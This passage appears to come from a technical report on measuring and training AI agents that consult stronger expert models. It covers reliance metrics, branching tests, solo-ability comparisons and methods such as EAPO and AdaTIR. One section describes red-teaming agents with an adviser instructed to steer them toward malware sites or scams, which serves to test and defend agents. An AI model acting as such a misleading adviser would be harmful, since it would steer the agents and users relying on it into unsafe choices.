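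When a person's own estimate and an adviser's are independent and equally good, the best weight for the advice is 0.5, but people tend to give it less. *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* found the same bias in people who had feedback on every answer. They adjusted to the adviser's quality but still missed an average of 13% of the accuracy they could have gained. Language models more often give advice too much weight.

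*Human aversion?* (Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha, 2025) adapted the measure to GPT-4, which had to combine two predictions into one. When both sources made large errors, labelling a prediction as human lowered the weight GPT-4 gave it by about 1.5 points out of 100, but had no significant effect on its reported trust in the source. The effect on weight is small and the model is old, but the result is still a reason to measure what an agent does with advice instead of asking how much it trusts the expert.

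Most advice to agents isn't a number. When an agent can only adopt advice or refuse it, each weight is 1 or 0, and the average is the number of times the agent switches to the advised answer, divided by the number of times its first answer differed from the advice. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) calls this the switch fraction. It leaves out cases of initial agreement, where the agent would have followed the advice anyway. But it counts switches to good and bad advice alike, so it can't show whether switching was the right decision. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* reviewed 22 studies of people who received advice from AI systems and found that eight reported this measure.

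Two separate rates can show this:

- **Correct switches:** of the cases in which the agent was wrong and the advice right, the share in which the agent switched.
- **Correct refusals:** of the cases in which the agent was right and the advice wrong, the share in which the agent kept its answer.

Research on people calls these rates relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. Adding the two rates and subtracting 100% gives the difference between how often the agent adopts good advice and how often it adopts bad advice. A difference of zero means the agent adopts both equally often.

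*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reports both rates for people with AI advisers, using ten datasets from fields such as medical diagnosis and misinformation detection. People switched to correct advice 34% of the time and refused wrong advice 80% of the time. Their overall switch fraction works out to about 29%, which on its own would suggest only that they are stubborn. The two rates show that they also distinguish poorly between good and bad advice, since they switched to correct advice only 14 points more often than to wrong advice (34% versus 20%).

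The experiment by Qu and colleagues gives the same two rates for language models whose six simulated peers all agreed.

| Model | Correct switches | Correct refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 5.0% | 81.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 39.9% | 38.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.0% | 20.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98.2% | 4.5% |

Qwen accepted nearly everything and Gemma almost nothing, but neither was good at telling right answers from wrong ones. The totals for Gemma, Mistral and Llama are below 100%, which makes these models look more receptive to bad advice than good, partly because the questions they first got wrong were probably harder. The refusal rates also need a baseline, because Mistral abandoned 51.7% of its correct answers even when the peers disagreed among themselves. Much of its low refusal rate therefore reflects instability rather than deference. The models are small and now old, and their advice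 came from a group of peers rather than a single expert.

To calculate either rate, a tester has to know what the agent would have answered without advice. Asking for that answer in the same conversation can change the result. *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026) cites an experiment by Ni and Zou in which hiding an agent's earlier answer nearly doubled how often it gave in to a wrong majority. The tester can avoid this problem by getting the answer from a separate copy of the agent.

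Testers should report the two rates separately, because a combined score can improve when people simply follow more advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged used-car prices with help from an AI system that was right 75% of the time. Some could see when the system's assessments of the car's photographs and specifications agreed. Agreement did not predict whether the advice was right, but people followed the advice more often when they saw that the assessments agreed. Their score for appropriate reliance rose, though the rise narrowly missed statistical significance, and they became no better at spotting wrong advice.

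### Planting wrong advice

A good expert makes few mistakes, so ordinary use provides little evidence about how an agent handles them. If the expert is right 95% of the time, about five in 100 consultations will produce bad advice, and in some of those the agent will have no correct plan of its own to keep. A tester can collect more cases by deliberately giving the agent wrong advice.

In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) tested how advice affected six recent models on 24 agent tasks. The agents had to find a safe download among malware sites, choose the best online listing while avoiding a scam, or pick the right one of four code changes. GPT-5 acted as adviser. It had the best solution and was instructed either to help the agent or to steer it away from that solution. Helpful advice raised the average success rate by 19.9 percentage points, to 91.1%. Harmful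 advice lowered it by 40.6 points.

A test of how much an agent relies on its adviser needs both helpful and harmful advice. Helpful advice raised Claude Opus 4.8's success rate by only 3.3 points on average, so a tester who gave only helpful advice might have concluded that the model hardly relied on the adviser. But harmful advice lowered its success rate by 75 points on the web tasks, although there were only four. Across models and tasks, an agent's success rate without advice didn't predict how well it withstood harmful advice.

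The models usually identified the harmful advice as bad. On a scale from −1 to 1, they rated the actions it recommended −0.47 on average, compared with 0.54 for the actions recommended by helpful advice. This matches the earlier finding that models adopt answers they had rejected when asked only to check them.

Testing both kinds of advice also shows how much a safeguard lowers success when the advice is good. In the safeguard Robinson and colleagues built, the model chooses its own action in one conversation and rates the advised action in another, without seeing the advice itself in either. A formula then determines which action to take. This raised success by 36.4 points under harmful advice but lowered it by 17.2 points under helpful advice. The safeguard therefore improves overall success only if at least 32% of the advice is harmful, which makes it a poor choice for an honest expert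 that is usually right.

Planted advice is informative only to the extent that it is realistic. An adviser that deliberately argues for the worst option may do more damage than an honest expert that makes a mistake, while random errors are too easy to reject. Real mistakes that the expert made on tasks with known solutions would be a better source of planted advice.

### Continuing from the same point with and without advice

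Branching is the most direct way to measure the effect of advice. The tester saves a task's state when the agent consults the stronger model, then continues the task several times with the advice and several times without it. Suppose the booking agent adds the time conversion in nine of ten continuations with the advice and in three of ten without it. Its follow-through rate is 90%, but the advice changed its action in about 60% of cases.

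*When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to single answers. One model passed a draft answer to a second model, which also had its own evidence, such as retrieved documents. The researchers kept the question and the evidence fixed and either hid the draft, showed it or reversed its conclusion. The second model could solve 2,667 cases by itself, but it got 297 of them (11.1%) wrong after seeing the draft. The researchers examined 82 of these errors closely and found that the model had copied the draft's specific wrong answer in 77.

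Besides advice, a consultation gives the agent an extra chance to reconsider, which alone might change its answer. To control for this, Gong and colleagues compared branches that made the same number of model calls. On database queries, GPT-4o mini lost 17 correct answers in the branch with the draft and 2 in the branch without it, so the draft itself evidently caused most of the losses. Telling the model to put its evidence first did not reduce them.

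ARIA's training comes close to branching for a full agent. The controller sometimes chose at random whether to consult, so Sowietzki and colleagues could compare attempts with and without a consultation in the same one of its 24 states. On the software tasks, consulting helped most just before submission. If the executor had received no earlier advice and its latest output was free of errors, consulting at that point raised the estimated chance of success by 54 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 15 to 85.

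The executor also ignored advice most often at this stage, so a developer who looked only at follow-through might have stopped consulting there and lost some of the most valuable advice. But the estimate probably includes more than the value of the advice. An objection from the expert at this stage also gave the executor another round of revision, which may account for some of the gain. Two attempts in the same broad state can also differ in many ways that true branching would hold fixed.

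The comparison also shows that judging advice by the next step can be misleading. When the executor had already received advice and its latest output contained an error, consulting again lowered the chance that the next step would run cleanly by 35 percentage points. Yet it raised the chance of finishing the task by an estimated 23 points, although the interval ran from −3 to 46. Good advice may require changes that cause errors at first.

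Branching requires many continuations to give a precise estimate. With 20 continuations per branch and success rates near 50%, the estimated effect of one consultation has a standard error of about 16 percentage points. Averaging over 100 consultations reduces this to about 1.6 points but requires 4,000 continuations. The tester must also restore the task exactly, which is easy for a code repository but hard for a live website.

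### What each measure can detect

The following example uses invented figures to show the measures together. Three agents each consult an expert 1,000 times, and the expert is right 950 times. The compliant and selective agents from the earlier table ask only when their plan differs from the expert's, and in every case one of the two plans is right. The third agent, which is self-sufficient, has the right plan 900 times, and in 860 of those cases the expert recommends the same plan. An agent without advice carries out its own plan.

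| Measure | Compliant | Selective | Self-sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-through rate | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Average weight of advice | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.29 |
| Correct switches | 90% | 94% | 40% |
| Correct refusals | 10% | 86% | 90% |
| Planted wrong advice adopted | 90% | 14% | 10% |
| Success with advice | 86.0% | 93.6% | 93.2% |
| Success from the same point without advice | 5.0% | 5.0% | 90.0% |

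The follow-through rate is the same for all three agents. The weight of advice distinguishes the self-sufficient agent, which already agreed with most of what the expert recommended, but it doesn't distinguish the compliant agent from the selective one. Correct refusals and planted advice do, because they measure uncritical adoption. Correct switches show that the self-sufficient agent ignores the expert in 60% of the cases where it needs correcting. Only branching shows that this agent has little reason to ask so often, since 1,000 consultations add 3.2 points to its success rate.

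*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) divides an agent's losses into those from adopting the wrong amount of advice and those from adopting the wrong pieces. It compares the agent with an ideal one that has to adopt the same share of advice but picks the best pieces. In this example, an ideal agent that had to adopt 90% would refuse all 50 bad pieces and 50 good ones, and would succeed 95% of the time. The compliant and selective agents therefore each lose 5 points by adopting too little. The compliant agent loses another 9 points by adopting the wrong pieces, and the selective agent loses another 1.4.

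An agent that always followed this expert would also succeed 95% of the time, more often than either of them. Adopting the expert's advice uncritically does little harm while the expert is this good. If the expert were right only 60% of the time, an agent that always followed it would succeed 60% of the time, while the selective agent would succeed about 91% of the time. The selective agent does better once the expert's accuracy falls below about 93%. A developer who replaces the expert with a cheaper one, or moves the agent to harder tasks, could push accuracy below that level without changing a compliant agent's follow-through rate.

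*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* found that a stronger executor has less to gain from the same expert, so a tester has to repeat these measurements after training.

None of the adoption measures shows solo ability. Suppose the selective agent could solve 40% of tasks alone before a round of training and only 20% afterwards. Its correct switches could stay at 94% and its correct refusals at 86%, because both rates measure only how it responds to advice. Branching comes closer, but it starts from a point the agent reached while it could expect help, perhaps with earlier advice still in its context. The 5.0% in the table isn't the compliant agent's solo ability either, because that agent consults only when it disagrees with the expert, and then it is usually wrong. Detecting erosion or forgone learning requires running the agent on whole tasks without access to an expert.

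## How to test whether an agent can still solve problems alone

To find out whether training with an expert has harmed an agent, a developer needs four scores on the same tasks, three of them from models working alone. The scores in the table are invented.

| Model | Expert available during the test | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, before training | No | 30% |
| Trained without an expert | No | 45% |
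| Trained with an expert | No | 38% |
| Trained with an expert | Yes | 70% |

The agent that trained with an expert solves 38% of tasks alone, up from 30% before training, so its ability has not eroded. An agent that started from the same base model but trained without an expert solves 45% alone. Training with the expert therefore improved the first agent's solo score by 7 points less than training without one would have. With the expert's help, the first agent solves 70% of tasks, so its reliance gap is 32 points.

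A developer who has only some of these scores can easily draw the wrong conclusion. The rise from 30% to 70% overstates how much the agent's own ability improved, because the agent keeps only 8 of those 40 points without the expert. Comparing 30% with 38% correctly rules out erosion but doesn't show that the agent would have scored higher if it had trained without the expert.

A fifth score, for the base model with the expert, shows how much of the gap existed before training. If the base model already solved 58% of tasks with advice, its gap was 28 points and training widened it by only 4. Most of the 32 points would then reflect how useful the expert is.

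The test also needs enough tasks. With 500 tasks, the 7-point difference has a 95% margin of error of about 6 points, and with 100 tasks, the margin is about 14 points. Comparing the two models task by task usually narrows it. Even with many tasks, luck in training can affect the result, because two training runs with the same settings can produce models of different ability. A careful developer therefore repeats each kind of training several times.

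### A zoom tool and five real scores

*What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* reports all five scores for two models that answer questions about images. Their helper was a tool that crops and enlarges part of the image, not an expert model. The researchers trained both models with GRPO on about 15,000 questions and rewarded only correct final answers. They trained the twins the same way, but without the tool. Each score is the average accuracy, in percent, across six sets of questions about fine visual detail.

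| Model and test | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, without the tool | 48.4 | 53.0 |
| Base model, with the tool | 41.9 | 61.2 |
| Trained without the tool, tested without it | 64.4 | 67.8 |
| Trained with the tool, tested without it | 63.4 | 69.3 |
| Trained with the tool, tested with it | 65.4 | 74.2 |

Both models gained at least 15 points when tested without the tool, so training with it did not erode their ability. Qwen2.5-VL ended 1.0 point below its twin, and Qwen3-VL ended 1.5 points above. A separate comparison in the study lists slightly different final scores for the tool-trained models without the tool (63.6 and 68.1), which are even closer to their twins' scores. Each score has a margin of error of about 2.5 points, so a small loss is possible, but a loss of 7 points would probably have shown up.

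The results for Qwen3-VL are also limited because its developers had already trained it to use this tool before release. Its base score therefore can't show how that training affected its ability to solve problems alone. Qwen2.5-VL had no such training.

The researchers split each model's improvement with the tool into two parts:

change in score with the tool = change in score without it + change in the gap.

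Qwen2.5-VL's score with the tool rose by about 23 points. Its score without the tool rose by 15, and the gap between the two scores grew by 8. Qwen3-VL's score with the tool rose by 13 points, because its score without the tool rose by 16 and the gap shrank by 3. Qwen3-VL needed the tool less as it got better at answering the questions alone.

A small gap between an agent's accuracy with and without advice can also hide large effects that cancel out. Suppose an agent solves 60 of 100 tasks alone. If advice corrects 10 of its failures but causes it to fail 8 tasks it would have solved, the gap is only 2 points. The researchers therefore measured the two effects separately. Training had mostly taught Qwen2.5-VL not to be misled by the tool. When the model called the tool, its error rate on questions it could answer alone fell from 39.8% before training to 4.4% after, while its accuracy on questions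 it failed alone rose only from 9.7% to 13.2%.

Qwen3-VL's rescue rate fell from 41.1% to 36.6%, but it didn't necessarily get worse at using the tool, because the questions it still failed alone became harder as it improved. With training, rescues became considerably more common among the questions the models had failed at the start, but increased little among those they still couldn't solve alone.

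These results are only weak evidence about expert models, because an enlarged image leaves the model almost all the reasoning to practise.

### How the benefit of tools changes during training

Cui, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-to-Self*, tracked the gap during training, again with image tools as the helper. They trained a vision model with tools and without them, four times each, using the same starting model and data. The benefit of tools peaked at 6.4 points at step 125 and later fell to 3.6.

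A shrinking gap is a good sign only if the model has learned to do the tools' work itself, rather than become worse at using them. Cui and colleagues suspect the model was learning, because its overall score was still rising while the benefit of the tools shrank. Learning can't explain the whole decline, because the tool-trained version's score later fell from its peak of 0.76, while the version without tools, whose best score was 0.72, kept improving.

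A more direct way to look for learning is the internalisation rate. It covers only questions that the original model failed alone but answered correctly once it saw a tool's output. The rate is the share of these that the tool-trained version could answer alone and the other version couldn't. It peaked at about 19% and then fell to 14%.

Those figures are for questions where the model's reduced copy of the image still shows the necessary detail. When the copy lacked that detail, the rate stayed at about 2%. The same limit applies to what an agent can learn from an expert model. The booking agent could learn to suspect time zones, but not to work out a fact about a new server that only the expert had seen.

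The 14% leaves out questions that only the version without tools could answer, so it is not a net gain. Two equally able models that each answered a random half of the questions would score 25% on this measure. The four-score comparison avoids this problem by counting losses as well as gains.

Cui and colleagues then developed Tool-to-Self, a method that teaches a model to replace its tools. Over the first 500 of 600 training steps, the chance that a tool call returns a real result falls from 100% to zero. When the training program withholds a result, the model writes what it expects the tool would have returned. The program also runs the real tool without showing the model the result, and rewards the model for matching it. The trained model averaged 74.3 without tools, compared with 70.8 for a version trained without them. By this comparison, forgone learning was −3.5 points, so training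 with tools improved solo ability. When the researchers instead withdrew the tools all at once at step 250, the average was 72.5.

The 3.5 points don't measure the effect of tool access alone because, unlike ordinary training with tools, Tool-to-Self also rewards accurate predictions and trains the model to reason as it would with the tool's real output.

### A large gap without evidence of erosion

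*EvoTER* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found much larger gaps in a robot agent. The agent uses GPT-6.1 Sol to choose its actions. Its tools handle perception, motion planning and control, and include a separate model that turns images and instructions into movements. The agent improves without changing its weights, by writing instructions for itself in a library of skills. This raised its success on 50 simulated household tasks from 53.6% to 80.4%.

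The researchers then froze the library and removed one group of tools at a time. They tested each version on ten tasks, with five attempts per task.

| Tools removed | Success | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | – |
| Perception | 50% | 42 points |
| Planning | 40% | 52 points |
| Movement model | 28% | 64 points |

The agent relies on its tools, but these scores can't show erosion or forgone learning. Zhou and colleagues didn't test the agent without the tools before it built its library. It might have scored 28% without the movement model even then. They also didn't have the agent build a library without the tools, which might have contained better ways of coping without them. The agent can't have lost ability in its weights, and deleting the library would restore the original agent.

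These scores don't measure how well the agent works alone either, because it kept its other tools in every test. A language model can't move a robot arm without a tool, so the four-score comparison suits tasks that the agent could in principle do alone.

### What can spoil the comparison

**Prompts that mention the missing helper can lower scores.** A tester can easily switch off the expert but forget to delete its description from the prompt. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* measured the effect of this mistake by describing a zoom tool to the base models but preventing them from using it. Average accuracy fell by 5.8 points for Qwen2.5-VL and 13.0 for Qwen3-VL, and on one set of questions Qwen3-VL lost 25.6 points. In the invented example, a 13-point drop would lower the agent's score from 38% to 25%, which would look like erosion. *PRIOR* (2026) tests models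 that use zoom and code tools, and it avoids this mistake by deleting the tool descriptions when it tests them without tools. It uses the same 6,431 questions with and without tools, including those for which the model had tools but didn't call one.

An unfamiliar prompt can also lower accuracy. When Cui and colleagues tested their finished model without the tools or the prompt's guidance about them, its average accuracy fell by less than 1.6% in relative terms. A tester can check for such effects by giving the base model and the twin the same several solo prompts, including one that says no expert is available.

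Even with a clean prompt, an agent might try to call an expert that is no longer available and then fail the task. This failure may come from habit rather than lack of skill. Briefly training both the agent and its twin to work alone could help tell the two causes apart. If the agent quickly catches up with its twin, it probably had the skill already. Cui and colleagues suggest a similar adaptation period as a remedy but haven't tried it.

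**Unequal training.** The agent and its twin should start from the same model and get the same tasks, number of attempts and number of updates. They may still use different amounts of compute, because consultations can make attempts longer or shorter. If the difference is large, the developer should also compare the two at equal compute. Otherwise, what looks like an effect of the expert could be an effect of more training.

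To measure the full effect of an expert, a developer should take the base score before the expert has contributed to training in any way, including by writing examples for preliminary training. Both versions in Cui and colleagues' experiment had first learned from worked examples of tool use, so even the one later trained without tools had learned something from them.

If the base model already solves 95% of the tasks, its twin can't improve by more than 5 points, so the test can't detect 7 points of forgone learning. Kumar and colleagues' larger model scored above 91 on school mathematics both before and after training, which left little room for training without tools to do better. Tasks that no model solves are equally uninformative. The best tasks are ones that the base model usually fails but the twin can learn, because these are the tasks an agent misses practice on when it asks for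 help too early.

**Training tasks reused as tests.** *Stochastic Teacher Intervention for Agentic On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes an agent whose task in a simulated home was to find two pens and put them in a desk. On an early attempt, a teacher model took over nine times. Much later in training, the agent completed the same task without help. It had clearly learned this task, but it might have remembered where the pens were, so the attempt doesn't show whether it could find something else in another room.

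Testing on training tasks could especially inflate the score of an agent trained with an expert. The expert may have led it to solutions that its twin never found, and the agent could repeat them without understanding them. Test tasks should therefore be new to both models and not near-copies of training tasks. The zoom-tool researchers removed training images that closely resembled any test image.

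An average score can hide an agent's losses on hard problems. Suppose 80% of the tasks are easy, and both the agent and its twin solve 95% of them. On the hard tasks, the twin solves 40% and the agent 20%. Their overall scores are 84% and 80%, so a 20-point gap on hard tasks becomes a 4-point gap overall. A developer can avoid this by grouping tasks by the base model's success rate before comparing the trained models. The groups must stay fixed, because regrouping tasks by what each model currently fails would mean comparing the models on different tasks.

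Such losses can occur during reinforcement learning even when a model trains without tools. In Cui and colleagues' experiments, training without tools raised the model's average score across six visual perception tests from 76.9 to 77.7, but its score on one of them, which tests the ability to find small details, fell from 78.5 to 73.3. An evaluator who compares a tool-trained model only with the original could wrongly blame the tools for a loss like this.

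Averages across tasks can also hide which kind of help an agent relies on for a particular task. The movement model mattered most to Zhou and colleagues' agent on average, but on a bottle-recycling task the agent succeeded 80% of the time without it and never without the planning tools. With only five attempts per task, these figures are rough.

### Students who practised with an AI tutor

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, ran a similar test on nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. They randomly assigned classes to practise mathematics with a plain chat interface to GPT-4, a GPT-4 tutor that gave hints without revealing the answer, or only books and notes. All the students then took an exam on similar problems without any help.

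The scores below, out of 100, combine the average of the group without AI with the effects estimated in an earlier version of *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*.

| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score without help |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes only | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT-4 chat | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT-4 tutor with safeguards | 64.5 | 31.7 |

The chat group scored 48% higher than the group without AI during practice but 17% lower on the exam. The tutor group scored highest during practice and about the same as the group without AI on the exam. Students in the chat group didn't think they had learned less, so asking them would not have revealed the problem.

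The group without AI corresponds to the twin, and the 5.4-point difference on the exam measures forgone learning. It doesn't show erosion, because the students took no comparable exam before practising. The researchers adjusted for the previous year's grades, but those can't show whether a student could solve fewer of these problems after practising than before. The chat group may have learned something, but less than it would have without AI.

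When the researchers asked the chat for answers, it was right only about half the time. Despite these mistakes, they attribute the loss mainly to students asking for solutions instead of working them out. An agent that consults a stronger model before trying a problem itself is doing something similar.

Other studies of students show that the harm isn't inevitable. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, tested more than 6,000 middle-school students a week after they had practised with or without AI. Students who had AI support and had to master each exercise before moving on showed small gains, of borderline statistical significance.

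Testing an agent differs from testing a student in several ways. A developer can copy a base model exactly, so the agent and its twin start out identical. The developer can also test the trained agent with and without its expert, without either test affecting the other. Researchers can't copy a student, so they need large random groups. However, a study of a thousand students has a sample of a thousand learners, while a comparison of one agent with one twin has a sample of only two, however many tasks they attempt.

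Students forget, so a test weeks after training can give a different result from one on the same day. In a chess training study described in Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning?*, the disadvantage from on-demand AI help was still there weeks after training ended. Waiting makes no difference when testing a model, because its weights stay the same between tests.

Students and agents also come to rely on help for different reasons. Some of the chess students knew that too much help would hurt their learning, but asked for it anyway when a position was difficult. An agent in training asks more often because the updates reinforce asking, and its developer can change the reward or withhold the expert. A student can also learn directly from reading a good explanation, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't train an agent to produce the advice it reads. The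 17% loss among students is therefore a reason to run this test on agents, but not a basis for predicting how much learning an agent would miss.

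## Training methods that use an expert and keep solo ability

To let an agent learn from help without becoming dependent on it, developers have tried withdrawing the help during training, penalizing its use on easy tasks, and crediting each call only for how much it raises the chance of success. The best evidence is for withdrawal, where a small model that learned with a larger one did better alone than an identical model trained without the larger one.

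### Withdrawing the expert

In EAPO, the method that Song and colleagues developed, a model with 7 billion parameters trains on mathematics problems and can consult three copies of an expert with 32 billion. Each attempt runs as follows:

1. The model reasons about the problem, then either answers it or sends the experts up to three questions at once.
2. The experts reply, having seen only the questions.
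3. The training program keeps each reply with probability 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of the current training step. If it discards a reply, the model has to carry on without it.
4. The model continues reasoning and may ask again, until it answers or runs out of turns.
5. The program scores the final answer, and the update strengthens or weakens everything the model wrote, including its requests for help.

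The model therefore receives every reply at step 1, half at step 2, one in ten at step 10 and one in a hundred at step 100. The program also gradually lowers the number of turns allowed.

The researchers removed the experts for the tests and used a prompt that didn't mention them. The paper's "Pass@32" is the average score over 32 attempts, so it measures how well a single attempt does. The term usually means that at least one of 32 attempts succeeded.

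| Model, tested alone | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AIMO 2025 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 51.73 | 37.19 | 38.68 | 42.53 |
| Trained without an expert | 67.16 | 55.09 | 55.22 | 59.16 |
| Trained with EAPO | 70.03 | 58.01 | 64.17 | 64.07 |

Most of EAPO's advantage comes from AIMO, a mathematics contest for AI systems. Each AIME set has only 30 problems, so EAPO's lead of about 2.9 points on AIME amounts to less than one problem. Two other results make it less likely that EAPO's advantage is due to chance. With a different starting model, Qwen3-8B, EAPO averaged 49.98 on the same three tests, compared with 45.44 for training without an expert. With the original starting model, EAPO also did better on seven tests outside mathematics, averaging 49.25 against 47.15.

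The gain depended on who the expert was.

| Expert during training | Average score alone afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 59.16 |
| Copies of the untrained model | 58.85 |
| Llama model, 8 billion parameters | 60.66 |
| Larger model, 14 billion parameters | 61.55 |
| Larger model, 32 billion parameters | 64.07 |

Experts identical to the learner gave no gain, so the expert has to contribute something the learner lacks. The Llama model helped a little although it was about the same size as the learner, which suggests that different strengths can be useful as well as greater ones.

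Learning from an expert can also erode a model's own ability. Training all of the model's weights to imitate the expert's solutions lowered its average score from 42.53 to 35.31. Training only a small set of added weights to imitate the solutions left the score almost unchanged at 43.24.

#### How quickly the help fades

Song and colleagues also compared four schedules for withdrawing the expert. The middle column below shows the estimated total help under each schedule, assuming 300 training steps and a model that asks for help equally often throughout.

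| Chance of keeping a reply at step *n* | Total help, in steps of full access | Average score alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1/*n*² | 1.6 | 59.76 |
| Always 2% | 6.0 | 59.65 |
| 1/*n* | 6.3 | 64.07 |
| 1/√*n* | 33 | 62.82 |

Spreading the same amount of help evenly over training brought almost no benefit, so the timing matters. Under the 1/*n* schedule, nearly half of the help arrives in the first ten steps. The 1/√*n* schedule gives about five times as much help in total but did 1.25 points worse, a difference that could be due to chance.

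Withdrawing help quickly also weakens the incentive to ask. In the earlier calculation with two choices, asking raised the success rate from 0.2 to 0.8, a gain of 0.6. If the program keeps a reply with probability 1/*n* at step *n*, the expected gain falls to 0.06 at step 10 and 0.006 at step 100. The agent therefore has little time to form a habit of asking first, and most of its training is in effect solo practice.

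These results therefore support temporary help but provide little evidence about an expert that stays available. Even the most generous schedule was discarding 94% of replies by step 300, and Song and colleagues call the method "temporary expert guidance" in their conference summary for general readers. A much slower withdrawal can also work, at least with tools. Cui and colleagues phased out their image tools over 500 steps, and their model also did better alone than one trained without tools.

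#### Call rates, penalties and weak experts

The model consulted its experts often at the start of training and much less later, while its accuracy held steady. Song and colleagues take this as a sign that it had internalised the experts' methods. But a model that rarely gets a reply would learn to stop asking even if it had not learned their methods, because each request uses up a turn. The model's solo scores are therefore better evidence of learning than the drop in requests.

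Early in training, the model with experts wrote shorter answers than the model without them, but later it wrote longer ones. This fits the idea that experts at first replace some of the model's own reasoning.

The paper says that a penalty on consultations also discouraged the model from asking the expert, but its reward formula contains no such penalty. A correct answer earns full reward no matter how often the model asked, a wrong answer in the right format earns 0.1, and a badly formatted answer earns nothing. If the formula is complete, the model stopped asking because replies and turns became scarce.

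The tests with weak experts used only the untrained model, which averaged 42.53 alone and 49.39 with ordinary expert replies. It averaged 42.82 when more than half of the replies were wrong and 42.92 when the messages offered no help. Bad advice thus removed the benefit of consulting but did not lower the score below the model's solo average. Because no model was trained with bad experts, the tests do not show whether one would learn to ignore them or pick up their mistakes.

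Before training, the experts' help raised the model's score by about 7 points. Song and colleagues also don't report the trained model's score with experts available, so its reliance gap after training is unknown.

### Charging for calls on easy tasks

A developer can instead leave the help in place and make it expensive where the agent doesn't need it. *AdaTIR* does this for mathematics models with a code tool. It makes 16 attempts at each problem and treats the problem as easy if more than 20% of them succeed. On easy problems, each correct attempt pays a penalty proportional to

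sin(π/2 × number of calls / 4).

The penalty is 0.38 for one call, 0.71 for two, 0.92 for three and 1 for four calls, the maximum allowed. The first call adds the most to the penalty, which encourages the model to try solving the problem without any. The penalty does not apply to wrong attempts or to attempts at hard problems.

To avoid sign reversal, in which a tiny penalty makes a correct attempt look like a failure, *AdaTIR* scores correctness and economy separately, then combines them:

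total score = correctness score + 0.9 × limited economy score.

The limit keeps the size of the economy score to at most 99% of the size of the correctness score, plus 0.0001. Incorrect attempts receive only their correctness score.

Suppose 12 of 16 attempts succeed, six with one call and six without any. Each correct attempt has a correctness score of +0.58, which the adjustment for economy changes to +1.09 without a call and +0.06 with one. A failed attempt gets −1.73. Training still favours a correct attempt with a call over a failed one, but it favours a correct attempt without a call much more. When all attempts succeed, the correctness score is zero and no attempt can lose more than 0.00009, whereas ordinary scoring gave such an attempt −2.65 in the earlier example.

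In an experiment with a smaller model, the same penalty without the limit led to a training collapse near step 1,100. That model scored 20.0% on AIME 2025, compared with 26.7% for both the version with the limit and a model trained with no penalty.

#### Results with no tool calls allowed

To test the models without tools, the researchers refused every tool call and told them to keep reasoning. In this test, *AdaTIR* scored 4.8 percentage points higher on AIME 2024 than a model trained with the same tool but no penalty. This suggests the penalty helped the model learn to do more of the work itself.

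The test has two weaknesses. AIME 2024 has few problems, so 4.8 points is about one and a half of them. The prompt also still offered the tool, and the comparison model was more used to calling it, so refused calls may have disrupted that model more. The comparison shows that *AdaTIR* preserved more solo ability than ordinary tool training did. It can't show what either model missed learning by training with the tool, because neither was trained without it.

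The penalty also made the model call the tool too rarely. The researchers sorted each model's errors by cause, leaving out problems that both models failed. On school mathematics, 91.6% of *AdaTIR*'s errors came from not using the tool when it was needed, compared with 32.8% for the other model. On AIME problems, this share was 26.5% for *AdaTIR* and 8.1% for the other model, while confusing tool output caused 38.2% of *AdaTIR*'s errors and 57.7% of the other model's.

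With a search tool, the method reduced calls only from 1.00 to 0.95 per question. The researchers stopped training early in that experiment, but they also note that a model can't reason its way to a fact it doesn't know. An expert that supplies reasoning would be more like the code tool, and one that supplies facts about a particular company's servers would be more like search.

*AdaTIR* measures a problem's difficulty by counting successes with help available, so a problem may look easy only because the expert solves it. The penalty also works by comparison, so it would do little for an agent that already asks the expert first every time and has no solo successes to reinforce.

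### Crediting each call for what it adds

CARL, the method behind the study by Kumar and colleagues, addresses the problem that the shared score rewards useful and useless calls alike. It divides each attempt into parts. The model first writes a search query or a short program, then reads the result and writes down what matters. It may repeat these two parts before the last one, in which it answers.

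A second component, the critic, estimates the probability *V* that the attempt will end in a correct answer. Each part earns the change it makes in that estimate:

credit = *V* after the part − *V* before the part.

The reward for the final answer is *R* − *V*, where *R* is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. The following made-up attempt fails.

| Part of the attempt | *V* before | *V* or result after | Credit |
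|---|---|---|---|
| A search finds the right page | 0.3 | 0.7 | +0.4 |
| The model notes down the wrong figure | 0.7 | 0.4 | −0.3 |
| The model gives a wrong answer | 0.4 | 0 | −0.4 |

The credits add up to −0.3, which is the result minus the critic's first estimate. GRPO would have given all three parts the same negative score, which would have discouraged a good search. CARL encourages the search and discourages the mistake in the notes. If the model already knew the answer, a search would barely change *V* and would get almost no credit.

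The method depends on an accurate critic. Kumar and colleagues trained theirs on 32,000 of the original model's attempts, half with tools and half without, before reinforcement learning began. In 93% of cases, the critic rated a question that the model could answer alone above one that it couldn't. It was less reliable in the middle of an attempt. Its estimate rose in 79.4% of cases when the model noted down the right fact, and fell in 72.1% of cases when the model lost a fact that the search had found.

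#### Fewer calls, tested with and without tools

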